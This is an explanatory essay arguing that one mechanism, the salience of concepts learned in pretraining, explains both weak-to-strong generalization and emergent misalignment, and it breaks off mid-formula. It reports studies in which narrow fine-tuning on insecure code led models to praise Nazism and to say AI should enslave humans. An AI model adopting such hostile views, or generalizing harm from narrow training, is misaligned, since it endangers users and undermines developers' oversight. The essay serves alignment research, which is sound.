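# Latent-concept salience as a shared explanation of weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment

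## Two experiments and the claim that links them

Weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment are two findings about fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing large language model further for a particular use. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed answers and ends up more accurate than those answers. In emergent misalignment, a model learns from a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, and then gives harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. One proposed explanation for both findings is that fine-tuning brings out whichever concept earlier training made most readily available, which is the truth in the first experiment and general harmfulness in the second.

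The earlier training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and so picks up grammar, facts, programming and many ways of speaking. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not yet behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a far smaller set of examples, often a few thousand. That is very little data for learning ethics or computer security from scratch, so a large change in behaviour after fine-tuning probably draws on something already in the model.

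### A student more accurate than its labels

Developers steer models with human judgements, which works as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad. But a model much more capable than its supervisors might write a million lines of code that no person could check. Nobody could test this problem directly, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used existing models as an analogy, with a small model standing in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superhuman system. The protocol has three steps.

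1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct answers to some task. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large base model, the student, on the weak labels. The student never trains on the correct answers.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, a rough measure of everything the large model can do on the task.

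The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 20 points, so PGR is 0.75. PGR is 0 when the student only matches its supervisor and 1 when it reaches the ceiling. It can also be negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports students that did worse than their supervisors when the supervisor had trained on a different kind of data. Because PGR is a ratio, small changes in student accuracy move it a lot when the ceiling is close to the supervisor. If the ceiling in this example were 62%, one extra point of student accuracy would raise PGR by 0.5.

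Burns and colleagues ran the protocol on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They used 22 language benchmarks (recast as two-way choices), chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models. A reward model predicts which of several answers people will prefer, and developers then train the assistant to score well on it.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing, even with naive fine-tuning, which means training on the weak labels with nothing added. On the language tasks, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half the gap, though the median was nearer 25% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. In chess, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% where the two models were close in size. In reward modelling, the student usually recovered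 only roughly 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This is a concern because reward modelling is the task closest to how developers align assistants in practice.

Those figures are from 2023, and better methods have followed. Burns and colleagues raised the language results with a confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, improved both the labels and the questions in mathematical tasks and reached a PGR of up to 100% on some models.

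It is strange that naive fine-tuning works at all, because the training objective rewards agreement with the supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. This should encourage supervisor imitation, where the student predicts what the supervisor would say instead of what is true. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data a student should learn exactly this, and PGR should be zero. They explain the better outcome as elicitation, which means getting a model to use what it already knows instead of teaching it something new. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels then only have to elicit that knowledge, which they may do even if many of them are wrong.

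### Insecure code and hostile answers

The other experiment began with a task that seems much less likely to teach general lessons. Betley, Tan and colleagues first reported the experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025, and Betley, Warncke and colleagues extended the work in a 2026 *Nature* article, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. "Misaligned" here means at odds with what developers and users want, and in practice it covers harmful, deceptive and hostile answers.

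The researchers took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model already trained to be a safe assistant, and fine-tuned it on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary help, such as a function that copies a file, and the reply contains only code, with a security hole that no comment mentions. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding requests outside the training set.

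They then asked it eight free-form questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They sampled answers at temperature 1, which lets answers vary between runs. GPT-4o rated each answer for harm from 0 to 100, and the researchers used a similar rating for coherence to discard gibberish. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers praised Nazi ideology, and others said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans.

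Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a control model on the same requests with secure code as the reply, and it showed no misalignment on any of their evaluations. Fine-tuning on code therefore does not produce the effect by itself. The security holes are necessary but not sufficient, because the effect also disappeared when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model and the questions. The *Nature* article reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. In the discussion under the original announcement, one of the researchers put the rate for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, at only about 5%. In the journal's published *Peer Review File*, a referee objected that the rates dropped to around 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o on a further set of 48 preregistered questions. The fine-tuning therefore makes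 bad answers more likely, sometimes only slightly, and even the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave answers free of obvious malice most of the time. A rate of 3% rather than zero would still need an explanation, but it would not support sweeping claims about how a model has changed.

Burns and colleagues started from base models, whereas GPT-4o had already been through safety training. This difference could have spoiled any comparison between the two experiments, because the hostile answers might have come from that training being undone. Betley and colleagues therefore repeated their experiment on the base version of the Qwen model. On a conference poster, they report misaligned answers at a rate of 58% after insecure code and 2.6% after secure code when the training data labelled the writer of the code as an assistant. With neutral labels for both speakers, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. The *Nature*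 article warns against relying on the absolute numbers for base models, since an answer that contains a malicious script may count as plain insecure code or as broader misalignment. Still, the effect evidently doesn't require safety training, since training on insecure code can lead to broader misalignment in a model that has only been pretrained.

### The argument in premises

The one-mechanism view is the claim that one process produces both results. It relies on two ideas, latent concepts and salience. A latent concept is a distinction or pattern of behaviour that a model has learned in pretraining and that fine-tuning can bring into use, such as the difference between a positive and a negative review, or the habit of giving harmful advice. Salience is how readily fine-tuning brings one latent concept into use compared with competing concepts.

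1. Pretraining leaves a model with many latent concepts, some of them more salient than others.
2. Fine-tuning on a modest amount of data selects among these concepts more than it teaches new ones.
3. The fine-tuning data underdetermine the selection, because more than one concept is compatible with them.

The conclusion is that when training data fits several concepts, the model learns the most salient one. A student model therefore outperforms its weaker supervisor when that concept is the correct answer to the task, and a model trained on insecure code becomes hostile on other subjects when the concept is general harmfulness.

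The premise about underdetermination fits the insecure-code experiment better than the weak-label one. Every insecure-code example is consistent with both a narrow rule (put security holes in code) and a broad one (do harm), so salience has only to break a tie. If a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the true answers differ from 40% of its labels, while "what the supervisor would say" matches all of them. A student that moves towards the truth is therefore moving towards the rule that fits the labels less well, and salience has to outweigh that disadvantage. The premise holds for weak labels only in the looser sense that training is short, the data are limited, and the rule behind the supervisor's mistakes may be hard to learn.

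Salience also has no agreed measure. Burns and colleagues suggest the accuracy of a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on a model's frozen internal activations to test what they encode, but they list a good definition of salience among their open questions. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* compares the broad solution with the narrow one and finds the broad one more stable and more efficient. Nobody has shown that probe accuracy, stability and efficiency track the same property. Without an independent measure, the argument risks being circular, because one could always say that reward modelling went badly because human preferences were not salient enough, and cite the bad result as evidence.

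### Who has argued for which part

Most of the premises have defenders, but usually for only one of the two experiments. The idea that fine-tuning on weak labels selects what a model already knows more than it teaches anything new goes back to Burns and colleagues, and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it as the usual working assumption in the field. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of it for small two-layer networks. Pretraining gives their student a small subspace of its input space, of dimension *s*, that contains the relevant feature, but doesn't identify the feature itself. Weak labels are enough to find it, and the number of training examples needed grows roughly as *s*^(3/2), regardless of the size of the full input space. The proof assumes the helpful pretraining, so it shows what weak labels can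 do if the first premise is true. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the labels a larger role. In its model, the student has the hard skills from pretraining and learns an easier, specialized one from the teacher.

A more explicit formula for selecting among concepts comes from Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization*. They build on models in which a language model's answer *y* to a question *x*, after it has seen some examples, is a weighted mixture over latent concepts *k*:

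P(*y* | examples, *x*) = Σₖ P(*y* | *x*, *k*) · P(*k* | examples, *x*)

The examples change the weights on the concepts but not the concepts themselves. In one of their illustrations, the concept is a persona, a consistent character that a model can adopt and that shapes its answers across subjects. A weak model answers questions in the voice of a pirate and gets the facts wrong. When GPT-3.5 is given a few of these answers in its prompt, it adopts the voice but gets the facts right. This is very close to what the one-mechanism view requires. But they also find that fine-tuning on the weak answers works poorly, because the student learns the mistakes along with the voice. So the formula describes prompting well but may not apply to fine-tuning, which both experiments depend on. The conflict with Burns and colleagues may come partly from the tasks, since theirs were mostly two-way choices,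 while the proof in Somerstep and colleagues concerns continuous outputs, where errors are harder to separate from the signal.

To explain emergent misalignment, the *Nature* article hypothesizes that the same internal features drive many kinds of bad behaviour, so training a model to write insecure code strengthens features that also produce other bad behaviour. Later work supports this by identifying a "misalignment direction" in a model's activations. Adding this direction increases harmful behaviour, and removing it reduces harmful behaviour. Commenting under Betley and colleagues' announcement, one of the original researchers asked why the model learns broad misalignment at all and guessed that this solution might be less complex than a narrow one.

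A few remarks connect the two results. A referee for *Nature* described fine-tuning as "inferring" the motives behind the training examples and giving them more weight, which would suit honest examples as well as malicious ones. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on one set of facts made a model more truthful about unrelated facts, as if it had moved towards a generally truthful persona. This looks like the opposite of emergent misalignment, but it is not weak-to-strong generalization, because the facts were presumably correct and the student had no errors to overcome. None of these works states the whole argument, with all three premises and both results. The one-mechanism view combines parts of them, and evidence for one part is not automatically evidence for the others.

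Three rival views explain one or both results. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) belongs to a line of theory that ties the student's gain to the structure of the label errors, and in particular to how far the student's predictions depart from the labels. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats broad misalignment as ordinary generalization from the training data. On this account, the generalization can be predicted from how the base model represents that data, and it is stronger for test questions that resemble the data. The third view builds on accounts of emergent misalignment as a change of character, such as OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) and *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026). It holds that a character is a different kind of thing from a task, so success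 in bringing out one tells us little about the other.

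## The one-mechanism view: fine-tuning as a choice among concepts the model already has

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the one-mechanism view a precise form. Let *c* be a latent concept, and let (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) be the fine-tuning examples, each a request and the reply that the model trains on. Then

P(*c* | examples) ∝ P(*c*) · p(*y*₁ | *x*₁, *c*) · … · p(*y*ₙ | *x*ₙ, *c*)

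P(*c*) is the prior, the weight that a concept has before fine-tuning. On this reading, the prior is the concept's salience. Each p(*y* | *x*, *c*) is a likelihood, meaning how probable the concept makes that reply. The left-hand side is the posterior, the weight after fine-tuning. For two competing concepts *a* and *b*, it is easier to work with logarithms:

log posterior odds = ln [P(*a*) / P(*b*)] + Σᵢ ln [p(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *a*) / p(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, *b*)]

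The first term stays the same during training, while the second grows with the number of examples unless the two concepts fit them equally well. Both terms are measured in nats. A lead of 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a lead of 7 nats means about 1,100 to 1.

This view comes from research on in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) shows that this ability appears when the pretraining text is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes for generating text. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same idea to practical language models, where pretraining creates the concepts and prompts evoke them. *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*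 (2023) moves closer to fine-tuning by adding a few new tokens to the vocabulary for each task and training only those, with the rest of the model frozen. Such training can do little except select among concepts the model already has, but ordinary fine-tuning changes far more of the model.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, comes closest to stating this view about fine-tuning itself. It proposes that pretraining gives a model a distribution over personas, and that later training updates this distribution with each training episode as evidence. A person who slips security holes into someone's code is probably not a competent, ethical assistant. They may be malicious or subversive, or perhaps just sarcastic, so training on such code gives more weight to those kinds of characters.

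The same reasoning explains why the effect disappears when the user asks for insecure code. The reply is the same, but the request *x* is different, and a well-meaning assistant is now about as likely as a malicious one to write it. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the example provides little evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues apply this reasoning only to personas, but the one-mechanism view requires it to hold for "the true answer" as well.

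### Weak labels: the evidence favours imitation

The numbers in this example are invented. A weak supervisor answers yes-or-no questions and is right 70% of the time. The student has two concepts available. "Truth" puts probability 0.70 on the supervisor giving the true answer and 0.30 on the other. "Supervisor imitation" predicts the supervisor's label correctly 95% of the time and puts 0.95 on its prediction. The average log-likelihoods per label are

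truth: 0.70 ln 0.70 + 0.30 ln 0.30 ≈ −0.611

imitation: 0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ −0.199

Imitation therefore gains about 0.41 nats per example. If truth starts with a prior advantage of 1,000 nats, imitation overtakes it after about 2,425 examples.

A lead of 1,000 nats is enormous, since it means odds of about 10⁴³⁴ to 1. A lead of a million to one is only 13.8 nats. The result also depends on how well the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes:

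| Share of labels that imitation predicts | Gain per example | Examples to cancel 1,000 nats | Examples to cancel a million to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.412 nats | about 2,425 | about 34 |
| 75% | 0.049 nats | about 20,600 | about 285 |
| 70% | 0 | never | never |

In the last row, the supervisor's errors are pure noise. Nobody can predict them, so imitation fits the labels no better than truth does.

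This is awkward for a literal reading of the formula. Just 34 labels would be enough to cancel million-to-one prior odds, and fine-tuning often uses thousands, yet students still end up more accurate than their supervisors. The prior odds may be much larger, the supervisor's errors may be hard to learn, or each training example may move the model much less than a full Bayesian update would. If each label had 1% of the effect of a full update, a million-to-one lead would last for about 3,350 labels. Student accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the second attributes much of the students' advantage to the difficulty of learning the errors rather than to salience.

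### Narrow bad data: the prior breaks a tie

When the training data is insecure code, by contrast, each reply is equally probable under the concepts "harmful everywhere" and "harmful only in code", so every likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the broad concept starts three times as probable as the narrow one, it remains three times as probable after 6,000 examples or any larger number.

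The examples still matter because they are evidence against the ordinary helpful assistant. Suppose this concept starts a million times more probable than either harmful one but makes each insecure reply half as likely as they do. Twenty examples are enough to cancel its lead. So broad misbehaviour should rise early in training and then plateau at a level that depends on the prior.

The same formula therefore covers both weak-to-strong generalization and emergent misalignment, but it predicts that they respond differently to more data. Salience should matter less as the student trains on more weak labels, and students do overfit to weak labels in practice. Training on more insecure code should not reduce the broad concept's advantage. Finding this difference would not count against this form of the one-mechanism view, and it would be more surprising if both effects faded at the same rate.

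Only examples from outside coding can distinguish "harmful everywhere" from "harmful only in coding". Ten good answers to everyday questions, each half as likely under "harmful everywhere" as under the narrower concept, would cut the odds of "harmful everywhere" by a factor of about 1,000. Mixing in a little good data should therefore fix emergent misalignment, though in practice it has worked less well than this. Bad examples from other subjects should raise the odds of "harmful everywhere", since a narrow concept such as "harmful only in medicine" can't explain reckless financial advice.

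Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four domains increased broad misalignment. Neither the sum of the weight changes from separate domains nor the greater variety of the data fully explained the increase.

Some evidence also suggests that the prior can be measured before fine-tuning, which the view needs to avoid circularity. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, recorded activations on their test questions before any narrow training, and from these could predict 20–50% of the variation in how well aligned the later answers were. The narrow training data also affected alignment, as it should if the posterior depends on both the prior and the data. They also tried several learning-rate schedules on one set of risky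 financial advice, and none gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This would make sense if the prior determines which concept the model adopts when several fit the data equally well, though other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

### Where gradient descent differs from Bayes' rule

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights to make the training replies more probable. It doesn't keep a list of concepts or calculate a posterior. The Bayesian description has more support for in-context learning, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that even there the model doesn't explicitly apply Bayes' rule to a written-down prior. The Bayesian formula is an idealization, and it would be a bad one if training depended heavily on things it leaves out.

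Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the order of the examples, but later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show a few good examples undoing emergent misalignment almost immediately. An exact Bayesian learner could not recover that fast if it had seen far more bad examples before. The paper then traced most of the effect to differences in response length. Once these were evened out, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Bayes' rule also allows such cycles if each phase contains enough evidence to cancel the one before, so the corrected result doesn't settle whether the order of examples matters.

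The formula also treats the concepts as fixed while training moves weight between them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data damaged the concepts. When the fine-tuned models answered questionnaires in various roles, they chose extreme ratings more often and were less consistent when a question was repeated in the same role. In Qwen3-235B, the internal differences between personas also spanned fewer dimensions than in the original model or a harmless control.

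Marks and colleagues accept that fine-tuning also teaches new skills, such as the syntax for using software tools, and they don't claim that personas explain all of a model's behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that their persona selection model doesn't predict how coherent the resulting character will be. It is also unclear whether the persona selection model will still describe assistants well as developers use more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. Enough training of any kind might weaken the prior.

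The most serious possibility is that training doesn't involve anything like inference. Nadaf distinguishes an inference account, in which the model treats bad data as evidence about whoever wrote it, from an accumulation account, in which training pushes the weights in whatever directions help with the narrow task. On the accumulation account, some of those directions also happen to control unrelated behaviour, so the broad change in behaviour is a side effect.

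His results are mixed. He compared the first training step on insecure code with the first step on the same code when the prompt presented it as educational. The insecure version moved the model further towards misaligned answers, as the inference account predicts, but the difference was only about 7% of the movement the two steps shared. On a comparable scale, a first step on harmless chat had a stronger effect than one on insecure code. After full training, the order was the opposite of what the account predicts, with a judge model rating 1.8–5.2% of answers as misaligned after insecure code and 4.5–8.0% after the educational version.

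Nadaf also looked for a direction in which the model can change without affecting its loss, which would explain why its character shifts so easily. He thinks the strongest form of the inference account predicts such a direction, but he found none. The loss curved about seven times more sharply along the persona directions than along random ones. All of these results come from a single 14-billion-parameter model in which insecure code had little effect to begin with, so I wouldn't abandon the Bayesian reading because of them. But the educational control is one of the main reasons for believing that reading, and it failed here. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalization as still contested, which seems fair.

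### A proof about passing on a concept

Somerstep and colleagues (ICLR 2025) give the most developed mathematical version of concept selection. They treat weak-to-strong learning as a transfer problem. The weak model has the right concept but limited ability, while the strong model has the ability but spreads its weight over many concepts. The aim is to pass on the weak model's concept without its mistakes.

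In the simplified setting, each concept *k* is a linear rule that gives the answer β*ₖ* · *x* plus random noise of variance σ². The strong model starts as a mixture of these rules with weights α*ₖ*. The ideal student would use only the intended concept, *k*\*. The weak teacher also uses *k*\* but applies it badly, either because its rule β*ʷ* is skewed or because its answers contain extra noise.

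Naive fine-tuning looks for a single rule that fits the weak labels without moving too far from the strong model's starting point. With a skewed teacher, the expected solution is

β̂ = γ β*ʷ* + (1 − γ) β*ˢ*

where β*ˢ* is the strong model's original average rule and γ, between 0 and 1, is larger when training holds the student less tightly to its starting point. This is a point on the straight line between the teacher and the untrained student. The intended rule lies off that line, so some error remains at every γ, however much data there is. If the teacher's errors are pure noise, training on its labels does eventually reach the right rule, but less efficiently than training on correct labels. Other theorems rely on different assumptions, such as data with a few dominant directions, and in those settings naive fine-tuning can succeed.

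Their alternative is refinement:

1. Put some of the teacher's labelled examples into the prompt of the strong model, before any fine-tuning.
2. Add a new question and sample the strong model's answer.
3. Repeat this for many questions, then fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers.

The examples in the prompt indicate which concept to use, and the strong model supplies the competence. For the refined student, the theorem bounds the error, up to a constant factor, by

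*d*σ² / *n*ᵣₑ + Σ*ₖ*≠*ₖ*\* (α*ₖ* / α*ₖ*\*) · exp(−ρ · *n*ᵢ꜀ₗ)

Here *d* is the number of input dimensions, *n*ᵣₑ the number of refined answers and *n*ᵢ꜀ₗ the number of examples in the prompt. The first term is the usual error from a limited sample. The second is the weight left on the wrong concepts, and it has the same form as Bayes' rule above, with prior odds multiplied by a factor for the evidence. The wrong concepts lose weight faster when ρ is larger. With a skewed teacher, ρ is proportional to the square of the overlap between the teacher's rule and the right one, so halving the overlap quadruples the number of examples needed.

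Their pirate experiment shows the trade-off. The student was GPT-4o-mini and the teacher was Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 10 for content and for pirate style. On a benchmark of truthfulness questions, training through an intermediate model scored 3.79 for content and 8.42 for style. Training on a mixture of the teacher's answers and the strong model's own scored 7.92 for content and 2.38 for style. Refinement scored well on both, with 7.33 for content and 7.99 for style.

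On mathematical word problems, naive fine-tuning never raised GPT-3.5-Turbo above its original level and often made it substantially worse. Fine-tuning on refined labels improved it, though GPT-4o-mini gained little. Comparing the student with its original version is a stricter test than PGR, because the student has to beat that version as well as its teacher. Somerstep and colleagues note that Burns and colleagues did not make this comparison.

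The follow-up paper *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a more general setting, refined labels also keep some error that more data can't remove. The error remains because a prompt with a fixed number of examples leaves some weight on every concept that could have produced them. The paper constructs an idealized procedure that avoids this problem but may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

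In both versions of refinement, the strong model selects a concept while processing the prompt, and fine-tuning only copies the result. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether fine-tuning on the original weak labels can also select a concept.

### Replacing the intended concept with a harmful one

The theorem doesn't require *k*\* to be good. If the pirate persona were replaced with a malicious one, and the weak teacher gave clumsy malicious answers on every subject, then by the same proof the strong student would learn to be competently malicious. This isn't emergent misalignment, because the teacher has already shown malice on every subject. We still need to explain how malice spreads from one subject to the rest.

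The proof depends on how far the intended concept and a rival disagree on the example inputs:

Δ*ₖ*² = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (β*ₖ*\* · *x*ᵢ − β*ₖ* · *x*ᵢ)²

The more they disagree, the faster the rival loses weight. Two assumptions ensure that they disagree: inputs are drawn uniformly from the whole input space, and the rules for different concepts are orthogonal.

Both assumptions fail for insecure code. Suppose *x* has two coordinates, the first representing coding and the second everything else. "Harmful everywhere" is then the rule (1, 1), and "harmful only in code" is (1, 0). Every training input has the form (*x*₁, 0), so both rules give the same answer, *x*₁. Δ² is therefore 0, the evidence factor stays at 1, and the rival keeps its prior odds however many training examples there are. The rules give different answers on a question about something other than code, (0, *x*₂). To cover emergent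 misalignment, the theorem would have to allow overlapping concepts and training inputs from a narrower range than later inputs. It would then no longer guarantee which concept wins, and the outcome would depend on the prior.

The theorem also excludes the rival concept from the weak-label example, "say what the teacher would say", because it assumes that the teacher's skewed rule has no overlap with any concept except the right one. If the student had such a concept, with β*ₖ* = β*ʷ*, that concept would fit the teacher's labels better than the right concept does, and each new example would strengthen it. In a second version of the proof, Somerstep and colleagues rule out weak labels that match another concept exactly, a case they call "obviously problematic for concept inference".

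Leaving that rival out seems reasonable in the pirate experiment, since pretraining is unlikely to have produced a concept of one small model's factual errors. It is less reasonable when the supervisor is a person, because pretraining text is full of common human misconceptions and a strong model may have a very good concept of what people would say.

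## The case from weak supervision: true answers are easy to bring out

If weak labels work by selecting a concept the student already has, that concept should be detectable before fine-tuning, and making it more prominent should make the student more accurate. Burns and colleagues tested both predictions in 2023. Their models are now several generations old, but their experiments are still the most direct tests.

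### Probes, task text and prompts

For a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on the strong model's final-layer activations. They compared the probes with full fine-tuning:

| Training of the strong model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the base model, using true labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a linear probe using true labels | 78% |
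| Full fine-tuning on true labels | 82% |

The 72% means that a simple classifier can read much of the answer from a model not trained on the task, but not all of it, since full fine-tuning does ten points better. The 78% is more surprising, because it means that fine-tuning on labels full of mistakes made the true answers easier to read. This closed 60% of the gap between the other two methods. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's answers, so the student encoded more of the truth than its answers showed.

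This is good evidence that weak labels teach a student more than its supervisor's mistakes, but weaker evidence that the student already represented the truth in an accessible form. A supervisor that is usually right produces labels that correlate with the truth, so a student that got better at predicting those labels would probably encode the truth better too. Fine-tuning on random labels would have been a useful control, but Burns and colleagues didn't include it among the five methods they compared. The result also complicates the Bayesian formula, which treats salience as fixed before training, whereas fine-tuning changed salience if probe accuracy measures it.

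Burns and colleagues then tried to raise salience deliberately. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on online reviews learns to represent sentiment clearly without sentiment labels. For reward modelling, they therefore trained the base models to predict the text of the conversations and candidate answers, including the answers people had ranked worst, but without the human preferences between them. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. When they also stopped training at the point of highest true accuracy, PGR reached 30–40%. They acknowledge that stopping at that point is cheating because it requires the true labels.

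A gain from unlabelled text can't come from the labels, so this is a better test than the probes. But some of the answers came from people or stronger models, so the text may have given the student examples of good work that its supervisor could not have provided. The extra training may also have worked just by adapting the model to this kind of conversation, rather than through salience.

The prompting experiment used seven language tasks and changed no weights. With five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, most models did poorly, but on many of the tasks the largest ones did about as well as they did after fine-tuning. Five examples can't teach a model much, so the largest models must already have had most of what they needed. Accuracy fell when a weak supervisor supplied the labels in the prompt, but for the largest students, prompting still matched or beat naive fine-tuning on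 weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both.

These tasks may have been too familiar to the models. The pretraining data almost certainly contained simple science questions much like those in one of the benchmarks, and Burns and colleagues suspect that this helps prompting more than fine-tuning. Knowledge that no person has written down might be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues partly address this concern with a computer vision experiment, in which they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without class labels. The students became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, so at least in vision, a student can beat its supervisor without having seen the answers in pretraining.

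*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no supervisor. Its method searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on these labels can match fine-tuning on true labels when the training set is small. I can't see how to explain this result unless it comes mostly from the model's own concepts, because the labels came from the model.

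*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* demonstrates a limit of the method with pairs of poems. The "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the model's instructions only asked which poem was better. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored no higher than chance. The preference was arbitrary, so the model could have learned it only from labels.

### Attempts to lean harder on the prior

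EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the basic experiment with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. Four of the 25 datasets were so easy that every model scored almost perfectly. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor. The team's default training included a confidence loss, so the result isn't purely about naive fine-tuning, but it shows that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models.

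The team also attributes the gain to the student's prior on the truth. If so, training that relies more on that prior should produce a better student. The team tried this in several ways:

- **Relabelling by the student.** They replaced the weak labels with the trained student's own predictions and trained a fresh copy of Llama on them. After two rounds, there was no consistent improvement.
- **Probes on the base model.** They fitted simple classifiers to the base model's activations, using the weak labels. They then used the classifiers' predictions directly, trained a student on those predictions, or dropped the 10% of labels with which the classifiers disagreed most. All of these did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, apart from occasional successes on individual datasets.
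- **Changes to the loss.** The confidence loss beat the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079. Neither an entropy penalty nor training only on examples where the student was unsure was convincingly better than the standard loss.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training may already elicit nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would explain why nothing helped. But one of the classifiers provides some evidence against this. It labels each example using the *k* examples with the most similar activations, and a larger *k* ties its answers more closely to whatever is prominent in those activations. On most datasets, its accuracy fell steadily as *k* rose above 50. This suggests that what is prominent in the activations often differs from the true answer, though it doesn't prove that the truth lacked salience,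 because a large *k* also blurs fine distinctions.

The team also expects that, after enough rounds of relabelling, the student will converge on whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function relates to the task. They warn that their negative results may not hold for larger models.

### A theorem about the starting point

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give salience a geometric meaning. Each input *x* is a random vector in *d* dimensions. It varies equally in all directions except one, the unit vector *v*, along which it varies more. This dominant direction represents the main concept that pretraining picks up. The true answer depends on another direction, *v*\*, through a fixed non-linear function *f*:

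true answer = *f*(*v*\* · *x*)

The supervisor uses the same function with a somewhat wrong direction, and the student has to learn a direction *w* from the supervisor's answers. The alignment coefficient

ρ = |*v* · *v*\*|

measures how well pretraining suits the task. It is 1 when the dominant direction is the true one and 0 when the two are at right angles.

Suppose first that the student has had no pretraining and starts in a random direction. In high dimensions, that direction is almost at right angles to the target *v*\*, with a typical overlap of about 1/√*d*, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. Yao and colleagues assume that *f* has no simple linear or quadratic trend for training to pick up, and that the number of examples grows only in proportion to *d*. Under those conditions, the noise in each training step overwhelms the signal and the student makes no progress. It fails even with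 correct labels, because the task is too hard to learn from scratch with that much data.

Pretraining, in this model, means finding the direction along which the unlabelled data varies most. The student starts there, and the weak labels only decide between that direction and its opposite. If pretraining uses α examples per dimension and λ is the extra variance along *v*, the overlap between the student's start and the truth is approximately

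ρ · √[(αλ² − 1) / (αλ² + 1)]

For example, when ρ = 0.8 and αλ² = 9, the overlap is about 0.72, an angle of 44°. When αλ² is below 1, the dominant direction is too weak to detect.

The next step concerns the region around *v*\*. Let *r* be the distance between *w* and *v*\*. Yao and colleagues prove that, close enough to *v*\*, the average training step on weak labels has a pull towards the truth of at least

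μ*r*² − φ*r*

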